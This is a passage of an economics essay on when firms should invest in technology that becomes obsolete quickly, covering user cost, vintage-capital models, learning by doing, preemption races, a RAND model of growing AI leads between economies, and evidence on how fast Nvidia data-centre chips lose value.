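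In this model, a firm that deploys can't pay to deploy again later. The same restriction exaggerated the advantage of waiting in the two-period example, but it matters less here because deployment is so expensive. With *ρ* at 0.2, replacing the system would be worthwhile only if the frontier reached 3.5, well above what the firm expects.

A more doubtful assumption is that the pilot teaches the firm twice as much as full deployment does. If both taught it the same amount, the pilot's value at an expected frontier of 1.8 would fall from 0.117 to about −0.045, and simply waiting would be better. At an expected frontier of 2.4, the pilot would be worth about 0.33 and would still be the best choice for a firm with a low *ρ*. So the advice to experiment holds without this assumption when progress is very rapid, but may not when progress is slower.

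The value of a pilot therefore depends largely on whether its lessons outlast the AI model it tested. Tewari's examples of lasting lessons include whether the firm can lawfully and reliably get the data it needs, how to measure output quality, and which cases need human judgment. A polished demonstration of one model's abilities may teach almost nothing of lasting use. He also recommends deciding in advance which results would lead to deployment and which would end the project, since pilots can otherwise go on indefinitely.

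In models that Hoppe surveys, firms that must pay for each trial are sometimes misled by the results and give up on a technology that would have been profitable. If firms can instead learn by watching others, each prefers that another firm go first, and in one such model a firm may never adopt the technology.

Even a good pilot provides only the learning from deployment, not the operating income. In Tewari's example with an expected frontier of 1.8 and a *ρ* of 0.2, a firm that deploys immediately earns 0.8 in the first period. If it earned about a quarter more, with everything else the same, deploying immediately would be as good as the pilot, even though the system would miss four fifths of later progress. The risk that rivals move first would further reduce the first-period income needed to justify immediate deployment.

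## The case that prices already allow for obsolescence: vintage-capital models

Whether a firm should deploy at once depends on what it would earn in its first years, which depends partly on how many other firms are waiting. If most wait, the few that own equipment face less competition and can charge more. Some economists argue that prices adjust until buying now and buying later are about equally good. On this view, obsolescence that everyone foresees makes equipment expensive to use but gives no advantage to firms that wait.

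### User cost

The argument starts from the user cost, which Dale Jorgenson put at the centre of investment theory in 1963. Suppose a machine costs *P* and the interest rate is *r*. Wear destroys a fraction *d* of its capacity each year, and the price of equivalent new capacity falls at a yearly rate *q*. (Greenwood and Jovanovic use the same letter for the amount of capital that one unit of consumption buys, but here *q* is a rate.) Each year the owner gives up *rP* in interest and loses *dP* to wear and *qP* to obsolescence. The rental *R* just covers these costs if

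*R*/*P* = *r* + *d* + *q*.

Economists still use this formula. Gourio and Rognlie (2020), in *Capital Heterogeneity and Investment Prices*, apply it to dozens of kinds of capital, from computers to houses.

If interest is 5% a year, wear is 5% and the price of new capacity falls by 40%, all as continuous rates, a $1,000 machine must start out earning $500 a year. If nothing better were coming, $100 would be enough. A year later, the same capacity costs $670 new and needs to earn only $335 a year. The year-old machine, with 95% of its capacity left, earns about $319. Its owner therefore makes most of the money early, and recovers half the purchase price, with interest, in less than 17 months.

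Rentals reach this level because buyers can wait. If machines earned only 30% of their price, nobody would order new ones. Existing machines would wear out, and the rental would rise until some buyers came back. If machines earned 70%, firms would order more, and competition would lower the rental. At 50%, a dollar invested in machines grows by 5% a year, the same as a dollar in the bank.

This equality holds for the marginal buyer, who only just finds the machine worth having. No single price can make timing irrelevant to buyers who would earn different amounts from the same machine. When the user cost of a $100 machine was $28, a factory that could earn $40 with it gained by buying, and one that could earn only $20 gained by waiting.

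People who need only a machine's services can also still gain by waiting. In the example, rentals fall by a third a year, so a scientist who can postpone a computation will pay less for it later. The computer's owner doesn't lose from the lower rental, because earlier customers have already paid for the fall in the machine's value.

Taxes change the required rental. JHU Econ's *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment* derives a version with a tax on profits and tax relief for investment. Without that relief, a 20% profits tax would raise the required rental in the example from 50% to 62.5% of the machine's price.

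### Why firms scrap machines that still work

The user-cost formula takes the fall in a machine's value as given. Leif Johansen, Wilfred Salter and Robert Solow explained this fall in separate works of 1959 and 1960. In their models, each machine keeps the technology of the year it was built, while wages rise with the productivity of the newest machines.

Solow and Johansen differed over what a firm can do with an old machine. In Solow's model, the firm can move workers freely between vintages, so an old machine gets fewer workers every year but never quite becomes useless. This lets economists add up machines of all ages into one capital stock, with more weight on the better ones. In Johansen's model, a firm chooses how many workers a machine needs before building it and can't change the number afterwards, so the machine keeps its full crew until the firm shuts it down.

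Salter's rule for shutting down a machine depends on its running costs. A firm buys a new machine only if it expects sales to cover all its costs, including the purchase price. Once the firm owns the machine, the purchase price is spent whatever it does next, so it should keep the machine going as long as sales cover wages, energy and repairs, even if a better machine becomes available.

This helps explain why old technology lasts so long. Greenwood and Jovanovic note that diesel locomotives appeared in the United States in 1925 but did not make up half of the locomotives in use until the early 1950s. Factories were slow to adopt electricity in the early 1900s, partly because their water and steam equipment was so durable. Tobacco, metal products and other fast-growing industries, which were adding new equipment anyway, tended to electrify first.

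To see how long a machine should last, suppose each machine needs one worker, and a new machine today produces one unit of output a year. Output per worker on new machines grows at a rate *g*, and competition for workers raises wages at the same rate. Today's machine still produces one unit, so its owner keeps less and less of it. If the wage reaches one unit when the machine is *T* years old, the wage at any earlier age *a* is exp(−*g*(*T* − *a*)), and the owner keeps the rest.

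Firms enter as long as a new machine earns more than it costs. Their demand for workers raises wages, which shortens the life of every machine, until the earnings only just repay the price. If a machine costs *k* years of its own output, this happens when

∫₀ᵀ exp(−*ra*) [1 − exp(−*g*(*T* − *a*))] d*a* = *k*.

With a price of three years' output and interest at 5%, the results are as follows.

| Progress a year (*g*) | Life of a machine | Owner's share of output when new | Value lost in the first year |
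|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 17.8 years | 41% | 9% |
| 30% | 6.2 years | 84% | 23% |
| 100% | 4.3 years | 99% | 28% |

Progress is 33 times as fast in the last row as in the first, but the machine's life is only about a quarter as long. Even if workers cost nothing, a machine would need about 3.25 years to earn back its price with interest, and nobody would buy one that had to be retired sooner. Owners get their money back in time because they keep a larger share of the output while the machine is new. Faster progress also widens the gap in output per worker between the newest machines and the oldest still in use, from a factor of 1.7 at 3% progress to about 70 at 100%.

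However, an interest rate of 5% is hard to reconcile with such rapid growth. With a constant workforce, a country growing at 30% a year on these terms would have to spend 107% of its output on new machines. One country could borrow the excess over its output from abroad, but the world as a whole could not.

In standard growth models, interest rates rise with growth, because people who expect to be much richer soon are less willing to save. If the interest rate is always two points above the growth rate, a machine still lasts 17.8 years at 3% progress and 16.2 years at 30%. At 100%, nobody would buy it, because even if it ran forever without workers, its future earnings would be worth slightly less today than one year's output, or about a third of its price. An economy could grow that fast only with machines that paid for themselves much sooner.

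Boucekkine, del Río and Martinez (2006), in *Technological Progress, Obsolescence and Depreciation*, study the same two forces in a fuller model. Faster embodied progress makes old machines unprofitable sooner, but it also raises interest rates, so machines have to run longer to repay their cost. For the parameter values economists usually assume, the first effect is stronger and machines have shorter lives, though doubling the rate of progress cuts those lives by less than half.

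In their model, machines become unprofitable because of maintenance costs, which are substantial in practice. They cite an estimate that Canada spent up to 6% of its national product on repairs and maintenance between 1961 and 1993, about half as much as it spent on new capital goods. Firms in the model also use a machine less as it falls behind the latest technology, so obsolescence speeds up the other losses that come with age.

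American data fit this pattern. Boucekkine and colleagues compared types of equipment and found that if one type's price fell a percentage point faster than another's, equipment of that type lost value more than a point faster. A buyer who estimates *d* from a period of slow progress and then simply adds a higher *q* will therefore set the required rental too low.

Firms can also buy older machines. *Optimal Investment with Vintage Capital* (Faggian, Gozzi and Kort, 2019) models a firm that can invest in machines of any age, though without technological progress. The firm ends up with more middle-aged machines than new or old ones, because new machines are expensive to acquire and old ones have little life left. With progress, second-hand prices should also adjust for obsolescence. In the example with 30% progress, a year-old machine would sell for 23% less than it cost, and its buyer would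 earn the same 5% as the buyer of a new one.

### How much growth came from better equipment

If most progress reached old equipment too, vintage models would matter little. Edward Denison argued in 1964 that embodiment was unimportant for American policy because making the capital stock a year younger on average would barely change output. Licandro writes in *Vintage Capital Growth Theory* that the controversy over embodiment and the difficulty of the mathematics both contributed to the long neglect of these models.

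Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, attributed most of postwar American growth to better equipment. Greenwood and Jovanovic set out the calculation, starting from the 4% yearly fall in equipment prices. About 17% of national income goes to equipment, so 4% progress adds 0.68 percentage points to growth directly. Part of the extra output is invested in more equipment and buildings, which raises the contribution to 0.97 points. Progress that helps all inputs equally adds about 0.54 points. By their count, progress embodied in equipment explains 63% of growth and general progress 35%.

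Much depends on how well price indexes capture improvements in quality. Cummins and Violante, in *Investment-Specific Technical Change in the US 1947-2000*, also estimated that equipment quality had grown 4% a year since the war, but more than 6% a year in the 1990s. Sakellaris and Wilson, in *Quantifying Embodied Technological Change*, compared factories that had bought their equipment at different times instead of using price indexes. They estimated embodied progress at 8% to 17% a year for a typical American manufacturing plant between 1972 and 1996.

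Those rates can hardly apply to the whole economy. In Greenwood and Jovanovic's calculation, even a rate of 8% would add 1.9 percentage points to yearly growth. That is more than all the growth they were trying to explain, so general progress would have to have been negative.

There is better support for treating the price trend itself as technological. The trend differs a good deal between countries, but this need not mean that something other than technology drives it. In *The relative price of capital and economic structure*, Samaniego and Sun (2020) accounted for the differences with productivity growth by industry and the structure of each economy, mainly the mix of capital goods it uses.

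The estimates have come down mostly because researchers changed how they average across types of equipment. Relative to consumer goods, computer prices have fallen by a factor of more than 3,000 since 1970, or about 16% a year, while the prices of many other kinds of equipment have barely changed. Earlier researchers weighted each type by how much firms spend on it, which gives computers a large weight because firms replace them often. Gourio and Rognlie showed that the right weight for explaining growth is each type's share of rentals.

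With spending weights, cheaper capital goods account for 0.52 percentage points of the 1.19% yearly growth in American output per hour from 1970 to 2017, but only 0.21 points with rental weights. Their share of growth was larger after 2005, at about 60%.

Choi and Lee (2026), in *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, separate equipment from buildings. In their model, cheaper equipment has added 1.32 points a year to American growth per person since 1970, while more expensive buildings have subtracted 0.50. Equipment's contribution is larger than in the earlier calculations partly because research also uses equipment, so cheaper equipment speeds up innovation. Choi and Lee attribute about half of the rise in construction prices since 1996 to falling productivity in construction. If official statistics miss improvements in buildings, the loss from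 buildings could be as small as 0.25 points a year.

For most purchases, obsolescence has been a minor cost. Computers made up only 3.5% of investment spending but account for more than half of the fall in the average price of capital goods. Without computers, communication equipment and software, the average price would not have fallen. Offices and factories became more expensive relative to consumer goods, so their *q* was negative, and a firm that waited to build paid more.

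### When old machines improve too

Disembodied progress can continue for decades without new machines. The Lawrence no. 2 cotton mill in the United States, which Greenwood and Jovanovic describe, installed no new equipment between 1836 and 1856, yet its output per hour grew by 2.3% a year.

Progress of this kind can raise the value of old capital if demand grows enough as the product's price falls. Suppose a software update lets every machine in an industry produce 30% more, and the extra supply lowers the price. If demand grows by about 2% for each 1% fall in price, the price drops by 12% and each machine brings in 14% more revenue. If demand grows by only 0.5% for each 1% fall, the price drops by 41% and each machine brings in 23% less.

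A gain like this lasts only while machines are scarce. If manufacturers can supply more at the old price, firms will order them until the rental falls back to the user cost. In Boucekkine and colleagues' model, a one-off improvement to all machines leaves their working life unchanged, because higher profits attract investment, which raises wages enough to cancel the effect of the higher profits. Continuing disembodied progress lengthens their working life by raising interest rates.

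An early investor may still do well. Those who own machines when the update arrives collect the higher rental until competitors can install more, while those who waited miss it. The $100 machine would be a better purchase for a buyer who expected such improvements when others did not.

### When progress is a surprise

Prices can allow only for what buyers expect. Suppose buyers of the $100 machine expect new ones to cost $80 in a year and accept a rental of $28, but the price falls to $40. After a year, the owner has $28 in rent and a worn machine worth $38, for a total of $66. Somebody who waited has $104. At the new price, the owner's wealth is worth 1.65 new machines, compared with 2.6 for the person who waited.

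One such loss does not refute the view, because rentals can include a reward for taking the risk. If buyers see a one-in-ten chance that the price will fall to $40, the break-even rental rises from $28 to $31.80. In nine years out of ten, owners finish $3.80 ahead of those who waited. In the tenth they finish $34.20 behind, so the two groups do equally well on average.

Waiting therefore does better than investing early, on average, only if buyers tend to underestimate progress, and it does worse if they overestimate it. Gourio and Rognlie note that, according to early work by Robert Gordon, official price indexes had probably missed part of the improvement in equipment. But firms that use the machines may judge them better than statisticians do.

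Even when prices are right on average, a firm that would go bankrupt after a large loss has more reason to wait than one that could absorb it. A buyer with good grounds for expecting prices to fall by 50% when the market expects 20% should also hold cash, just as an investor should not buy a share they think is overpriced.

An acceleration hurts some firms more than others. Kogan and Papanikolaou, in *Growth Opportunities, Technology Shocks, and Asset Prices*, divide a firm's value into the assets it already owns and its opportunities to invest in new ones. Advances in new equipment affect the two parts differently, and the shares of firms with similar growth opportunities tend to move together. A firm with cash and good projects has less to lose from a sudden advance than one that has just filled its factory with equipment.

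Past surprises in computing could not have destroyed much of the economy's wealth, because computers made up only about 0.5% of the American capital stock on average. A sudden halving of their price would have cost owners about 0.25% of the stock's value. The loss would be far larger in an economy where computers made up much of the wealth.

Old machines may also lose value more slowly than the technology improves, because firms take time to learn to use the new ones. Greenwood and Jovanovic simulated an economy in which embodied progress suddenly speeds up from 3.5% to 5% a year. Output per worker first falls behind its old trend and takes about thirty years to catch up, compared with about twenty if firms don't need to learn. During such a transition, new machines compete less strongly with old ones than their technical specifications suggest.

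### Paying for replacement out of depreciation

In *Capital growth since the 19th century*, Getty and Tkachenko (2026) offer a more optimistic account of creative destruction, the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term for the replacement of old technology by new. They argue that, across the economy, depreciation of the old technology pays for the new. On their account, the money that owners of horse-drawn buggies had already recovered from using them paid for the cars that replaced them.

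If the owner of the $100 machine spends the $4 of interest in its $28 rental and invests the other $24, that buys 0.30 of a new machine at $80. Adding the remaining 95% of the old machine gives the owner the capacity of 1.25 machines. The owner's wealth is still $100, so capacity has grown by a quarter without any net saving (saving beyond what offsets depreciation).

Getty and Tkachenko accept that owners recover only the losses they expected, but think unexpected losses need not be common, because sellers have a reason to avoid causing them. Customers who have recovered the cost of their old equipment have more money to spend on its replacement. Getty and Tkachenko therefore argue that sellers do best by phasing in new technology about as fast as the old depreciates.

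The evidence comes from the national accounts of 94 countries, some of which go back to the nineteenth century. Net saving averaged 57.6% of the growth in the market value of capital, so it could not have paid for all of it. Getty and Tkachenko then compared changes from one year to the next, and found that changes in net saving matched only 1.6% of the changes in capital growth. They concluded that net saving contributes almost nothing to the growth of capital.

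The year-to-year comparison cannot support such a strong conclusion. Over short periods, the market value of a country's capital rises and falls with share and house prices. Saving cannot track those swings, even if it funds much of the growth in capital over decades. Getty and Tkachenko expect the swings to average out over time, but comparing successive years makes them more prominent.

They find the same pattern with a measure of capital's productivity, but the measure has a related problem. They calculate productivity by adding the growth in capital's market value to the cash owners take out, so a stock market boom counts as a rise in productivity even if no machine has produced anything more. The 57.6% figure depends less on short-term swings, and it leaves open the possibility that saving paid for more than half of the growth.

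National totals are also a poor guide to when one firm should buy. Depreciation across a whole economy could cover the cost of every new word processor while a company that had just bought a thousand typewriters lost most of what it spent on them. A seller has less reason to introduce better machines slowly when it has competitors. A newcomer with a better machine gains customers by making its rivals' equipment obsolete early, and it has no existing sales to protect.

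## The case for investing first

A newcomer can win customers with a better machine only if somebody has developed it. If progress depends on purchases, a firm that waits is relying on others to buy now. Even if they do, a rival may take its customers in the meantime, or build a lead that grows by itself.

### Learning by doing

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright reported that aircraft took less labour to build as their makers gained experience. In Wright's formula, as Geanakoplos gives it in *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, the *N*th airframe takes *b*/∛*N* hours of work, where *b* is the time needed for the first. Each doubling of the number built therefore cuts the labour per airframe by about 20%, which is why RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* calls this both the "minus one-third curve" and the "eighty per cent curve".

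Kenneth Arrow, who turned learning by doing into a theory of economic growth in 1962, objected to treating progress as a function of time. He called trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance" and complained that they gave policymakers nothing to change. He surveyed theories of learning and concluded that people learn by solving new problems rather than repeating old ones, so he measured an economy's experience by its total investment to date.

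Suppose an industry has built 1,000 machines, the next one costs $100, and the price falls by 20% with each doubling of the total built. The price will be $80 after 2,000 machines, $64 after 4,000 and $51 after 8,000. If the industry builds 1,000 a year, the first 20% fall takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four. If everybody stops buying, the price stays at $100.

A buyer can't easily tell from past prices whether waiting is safe. When output grows at a steady percentage rate, learning by doing makes the price fall at a steady rate too, just as it would if progress depended only on time. Falling prices may also cause output to grow, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

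Suppose ten firms each want 100 of these machines, and each machine would earn $15 over the coming year. Ignoring interest and wear, if the other nine firms buy now, a firm that waits will pay only $81 a machine next year. It saves $19 a machine and gives up $15 in earnings, so it gains by waiting. But if all ten wait, the price next year will still be $100, and each firm will have lost $15 a machine.

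The likely result is that seven firms buy and three wait. If six others buy, a firm would save only $14 by waiting, so it buys too. If seven others buy, it would save almost $16, so it waits. Learning by doing limits how many firms can profit from waiting, but it does not mean that every firm should invest at once.

### Who pays for the lessons

The seven early buyers pay for an improvement that benefits everyone. One extra machine built today moves every later machine one place along the learning curve. Over the next 3,000 machines, the savings add up to $36, the same as the fall in price from $100 to $64. That is about a cent per machine, so no single buyer has much reason to care. Even a firm that expects to buy a tenth of those machines gets back only $3.60 of the $36.

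The case for investing first is strongest for a manufacturer that makes all the machines and keeps its methods secret, because it keeps what it learns. Each extra machine it builds today lowers its later costs by $36, so it could sell a machine that costs $100 to make for as little as $64 without losing money in the long run.

Most firms keep only part of the gain from investing first. Mookherjee and Ray (1991), in *On the Competitive Pressure Created by the Diffusion of Innovations*, study a dominant firm whose latest technology gradually spreads to smaller competitors. Under price competition, the firm spaces out its innovations, and the industry alternates between innovating and copying. Faster copying has an ambiguous effect on the leader's incentive to innovate. It cuts the profit from each innovation, but it also erodes the leader's current advantage, so the leader has less to lose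 by introducing the next one.

A firm can also lose some of what it has learned. In *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production, the economist Lanier Benkard found that only part of a maker's experience carried over from one generation of aircraft to the next. Costs therefore tend to rise when a maker introduces a new model. An early investor who expects years of practice to help with the next generation of technology should allow for this loss, as should an AI developer moving between model versions.

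Not all progress comes from experience. In *Learning from 'Learning by Doing'* (1997), Solow combined Arrow's idea of learning by doing with separate innovations that arrive at random. Learning by doing reduces the labour needed for each unit of output fairly smoothly, at a pace that depends on how much firms invest in new equipment, while each innovation cuts it suddenly. If every firm in the model stopped investing, the smooth improvement would stop, but a patient buyer could still hope for an innovation.

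### Buying before a rival does

The ten firms in the example did not compete for customers. When firms do compete, the one that adopts a new technology first can take business from the others, which gives it a reason to buy before the price has finished falling.

*On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) analysed two identical firms deciding when to adopt a technology that lowers their production costs. Suppose each firm earns $50 a year with the old technology. If one adopts alone, it earns $100 a year and its rival's profit falls to $40. Once both have adopted, each earns $70. The technology costs $800 today, its price falls at a continuous rate of 20% a year, and the interest rate is 5%.

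A firm that delays the purchase saves 25% of the price per year, which is the user cost without wear. The first firm to adopt raises its profit by $50 a year, so it should buy when the price has fallen to $200, after 6.9 years. The second raises its profit by only $30 a year, from $40 to $70, so it should wait until the price has fallen to $120, after 9.5 years. The identical firms therefore adopt at different dates, and the earlier one earns more.

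In Reinganum's model, firms commit to their purchase dates in advance. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied firms that can't. If one firm plans to buy after 6.9 years, the other would profit more by buying slightly earlier and becoming the leader. The first firm would then want to buy earlier still. Leading becomes more expensive with each step, until leading and following are equally profitable. In the example, this happens after 3.4 years, when the leader pays $401 for the technology.

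The table gives the present value of each firm's profits after paying for the technology.

| | First adoption | Second adoption | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms commit to dates | 6.9 years | 9.5 years | $1,192 | $1,157 |
| Either firm can forestall the other | 3.4 years | 9.5 years | $1,130 | $1,130 |
| Both wait together | 11.5 years | 11.5 years | $1,180 | $1,180 |

The contest halves the time to the first adoption and leaves both firms poorer. The follower loses because it spends six years, rather than two and a half, competing against a better-equipped rival.

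Both firms would do better if they both waited 11.5 years, but either could instead adopt alone after 6.9 years and make $1,192. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that firms can wait together if the advantage of being first is small enough. In the example, the firms could wait together if a firm that adopted alone earned $85 a year instead of $100.

This argument explains why firms invest early, but it doesn't show that doing so earns them large profits. A firm whose rival is about to buy after 3.4 years loses nothing by letting the rival go first, but it can't count on being first if it waits for the more profitable date of 6.9 years. Profits are equal when there are two firms, but Fudenberg and Tirole found that this result does not generally hold for larger groups.

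Evidence that firms behave this way is thin. Hoppe cites a study by David Genesove of American daily newspapers that switched to offset printing between 1964 and 1967. Where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new presses, as expected if rivalry speeds up adoption. But a town that has lost a newspaper may also be a poor place to invest. A study of British firms that bought computer-controlled machine tools found little sign that the order of adoption mattered.

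Small leads can matter more when only one firm can win. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues describe conditions under which an arbitrarily small head start makes rivals drop out, but the race stays open if a firm that has fallen behind can leapfrog the leader.

A firm's lead can also persist when technology keeps improving and firms can buy repeatedly. Hoppe describes a model by Michael Riordan and David Salant in which, if two firms compete on price, one makes every purchase because it would always buy before its rival. If the firms instead compete by choosing how much to produce, they may take turns upgrading. Owning the newest equipment therefore helps a firm stay ahead in some markets but not others.

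### When the later firm does better

In Reinganum's model, the technology gets cheaper over time but its quality doesn't improve. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) models a new product whose quality rises for as long as a firm keeps developing it. Two firms can each launch once. The first to launch has the market to itself for a while, and the second launches later with a better product.

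Sometimes this leads to the same race as before. But if firms gain enough from offering different products, one firm launches early, at the date that is best for it, and the other waits, launches a better product and earns more. The early firm can't take over the later firm's role, because it can't make its rival go first. Each firm would prefer to be second, so neither has a reason to rush.

In the worked example, customers differ in how much they value quality. The formulas imply that the later firm earns more only if the least demanding customers value quality less than about 3.4% as much as the most demanding ones do. Even then, it earns at most 3.5% more than the early firm. The example also assumes that every customer buys from one of the two firms, even if the product is worth far less to them than its price.

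Hoppe describes a version, analysed with Ulrich Lehmann-Grube, in which customers can refuse to buy. In this version, firms always race to be first if quality improves at no cost to them, but the later firm has the advantage if development is expensive enough. A firm that waits for its suppliers to improve their equipment pays little for the improvement, so its situation is probably closer to the one in which firms race.

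The race can also disappear if the technology might turn out to be useless. In one of Hoppe's models, the first adoption reveals to both firms whether the technology works. The firms race if success is likely, but if it is unlikely enough, each prefers to wait for the other to adopt first. A slight fall in the chance of success can therefore make both firms better off by stopping the race.

An established firm has another reason to hold back, since a new product destroys the profits of its old one. Yet Dutta and colleagues show that it may have to launch first. A newcomer has no existing profits to lose, so if it planned to launch first, it would want to do so early. If the newcomer lets its best date for launching first pass, the established firm can infer that it plans to launch second with a better product. If the established firm's current profits are modest, its best response is then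 to launch first, even though that role is less profitable.

In these models, the early firm cannot pull further ahead. Dutta and colleagues let it keep improving its product after launch, but assume that it improves more slowly than the rival still in the laboratory. If a firm learns more from customers than from laboratory work, this assumption fails and the case for launching early is stronger.

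### Leads that grow

The last argument for investing first is that a lead can widen by itself. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026), an economist at the American research organisation RAND, studies when a temporary head start fades and when it turns into lasting dominance. The paper considers two economies that compete in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any work people can do.

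The model tracks the leader's advantage in technology (*x*), in how widely it deploys AI (*z*) and in hardware (*h*). Each gap is a logarithm, so zero means that the two sides are equal and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Once the head start is over, and with the rates at which leads decay written as positive numbers, the equations are

d*x*/d*t* = *β* min(*z*, *h*) − *ux*,

d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* − *vz* − *τ* max(*z* − *h*, 0),

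d*h*/d*t* = *μy* − *wh*.

In the first equation, *β* represents learning by doing. The leader learns only from AI systems that are running, so the equation uses the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps. In the second, better technology encourages deployment at a rate *ρ*, and *τ* holds deployment back when there is too little hardware. In the third, *μ* measures how much a higher income, *y*, increases hardware.

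The follower catches up at rates *u*, *v* and *w*. If *u* is 0.14, half of a technology lead disappears in five years unless something renews it. When ordinary capital adjusts quickly and costs both sides the same, the income gap *y* equals *x* + *z*, or *x* + *h* if hardware is the bottleneck.

If there is plenty of hardware, a lead grows when

*βρ* > *uv*.

The left side is the strength of the loop in which deployment improves technology and better technology increases deployment. The right side is the strength of catching up. If *u* is 0.14, *v* is 0.17 and both *β* and *ρ* are 0.2, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.024, so the lead grows.

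If hardware is scarce, the condition becomes

*βμ* > *u*(*w* − *μ*).

The leader's income pays for hardware, which lets it run more AI. The experience of running that AI improves the technology, which raises income again. A shortage of hardware slows the leader at first, but may protect its lead later if a poorer follower can't afford to keep up.

More simply, the gap also grows without either loop if AI speeds up AI research so much that a technology lead produces a larger lead, which makes *u* negative. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

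The follower may need to catch up in more than technology. In a blog version of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma uses the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for efficient models. Greater efficiency can close a gap in AI capabilities without closing the gaps in deployment or infrastructure.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows most of these rates, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. The leader's head start was 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and ordinary capital adjusted either quickly or slowly, with 500 runs for each combination. On its own, the largest two-year head start would put the leader about seven times ahead in technology, deployment or hardware.

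Sytsma counts a run as divergent if its feedback makes gaps grow, and separately records whether the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's. The shares of runs for the shortest and longest head starts follow.

| Head start | Capital adjustment | Converges | Diverges, below 100-fold | Diverges, reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
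| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start hardly changes how often the two sides diverge, but it makes extreme gaps more common. Overall, about 79% of runs diverged and 51% reached a 100-fold gap. But in the divergent runs that stayed below a 100-fold gap, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

These shares are weak evidence of how likely dominance is, because they depend largely on the ranges from which the parameters were drawn. Sytsma drew −*u* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so a technology lead was self-reinforcing by assumption in about 62.5% of runs. Those runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached 100-fold. The other 82 were about 5% of the roughly 1,500 runs in which technology leads decayed.

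The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough guess. The estimate assumes that software efficiency doubles every six months and that automated research makes this four times as fast. It also assumes that only half of software progress is relevant to the economy and that only a quarter of the speed-up becomes a lasting advantage over the follower. Sytsma drew *β* and *ρ* from anywhere between 0 and 1 because there is no historical evidence for either.

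The runs without an intelligence explosion are better evidence about ordinary reinvestment. Of the 82 extreme cases, 80 came from the hardware loop and only two from the loop between deployment and technology. The second loop often starts a divergence, but a hardware shortage tends to limit deployment before the gap becomes extreme.

Followers also had more chance to recover when there was no intelligence explosion. Sytsma simulated measures to slow the leader, such as restrictions on chips and supply chains, starting when it was five times as rich as the followers. At medium strength, these measures prevented a 100-fold gap in 67.5% of the cases without an intelligence explosion but only 6.2% of those with one.

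### Obsolescence and the hardware lead

Obsolescence enters this model through *w*, the rate at which a hardware lead decays. If old chips quickly become nearly worthless, a large stock of them protects the leader for only a short time. Suppose *u* is 0.14, *β* is 0.2 and *μ* is 0.1, and hardware is the bottleneck. The left side of the reinvestment condition is then 0.02. If *w* is 15% a year, the right side is 0.007 and the lead grows. If *w* is 30%, the right side is 0.028 and the lead shrinks. The threshold between growth and shrinkage is a *w* of about 24%.

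The two outcomes take a long time to separate. A leader that starts 20% ahead in both technology and hardware is initially 44% richer than the follower. After 20 years, it is 2.9 times as rich if its hardware lead decays by 15% a year, and still 25% richer if the lead decays by 30%. Even in the divergent case, a 100-fold gap would take about 47 years to develop.

Sytsma based the range for *w*, roughly 10% to 37% a year, on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres, not on how fast chips lose value. The range therefore mainly describes how quickly a follower can add capacity. Ordinary capital has its own depreciation rate, which is the same for both sides. Raising the upper limit of that rate to 25%, to allow for data centres that lose value quickly, made no material difference to how often the economies diverged.

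A further difficulty with using *w* for obsolescence is that the calculation above doubles *w* but leaves *μ* at 0.1. If both sides spend the same share of income on hardware, *μ* should rise with *w*, because a stock that turns over faster depends more on current income. In Sytsma's equation for ordinary capital that adjusts slowly, the capital gap likewise moves towards the income gap at the rate of depreciation.

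If hardware followed the same rule, *μ* would equal *w*. The right side of the reinvestment condition would be zero, so any learning by doing would make the lead grow. Faster obsolescence would make it grow faster. With *u* and *β* as before, the gap in logarithms would grow by about 12% a year if hardware turned over at 15%, and by 18% if it turned over at 30%. The leader's old chips would lose their value sooner, but it would still have the larger income to replace them.

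Neither version of the model can show whether a follower should wait, because neither includes hardware vintages. A dollar spent on hardware buys no more computing power in year ten than in year one, and both sides save fixed shares of their income. The equations therefore can't represent a follower that holds cash until better chips arrive, or a leader that has just spent everything on chips about to become obsolete.

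## How fast AI chips lose value

A leader that has spent everything on chips is in trouble only if the chips lose value quickly. People who disagree about how quickly they do often measure different things: how long chips work, how long firms take to write off their cost, what they rent for as they age, and what they sell for used. These measures gave very different results in 2026. Firms wrote chips off over five or six years, while rents for several-year-old chips rose for much of the year, and used chips of one model sold for more than their original price.

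Nearly all the evidence concerns Nvidia's data-centre chips. The A100 dates from 2020, the H100 reached most customers in 2023, and the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, followed in 2024. The B200 and B300 belong to a newer generation called Blackwell.

### How long chips work

Chips usually still work when their owners no longer want them. Microsoft's Azure cloud scheduled its machines with Nvidia's K80, P100 and P40 chips for retirement in August and September 2023, seven to nine years after the chips launched. Machines with V100 chips followed in September 2025. *On GPU Depreciation*, by Ornn, a company that publishes chip-rental prices, uses these dates to argue that new technology, rather than hardware failure, drives the loss of value. Counting from launch somewhat overstates how long the chips were in use, because Azure did not install every chip in the year it came out.

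Chip failures still cost money. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, if every interruption had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed in a year. Many such faults do not destroy the chip, so the true loss was probably smaller. University of Illinois researchers studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a supercomputer with about a thousand Nvidia chips, and projected that larger systems would need about 5% spare capacity to cover failures.

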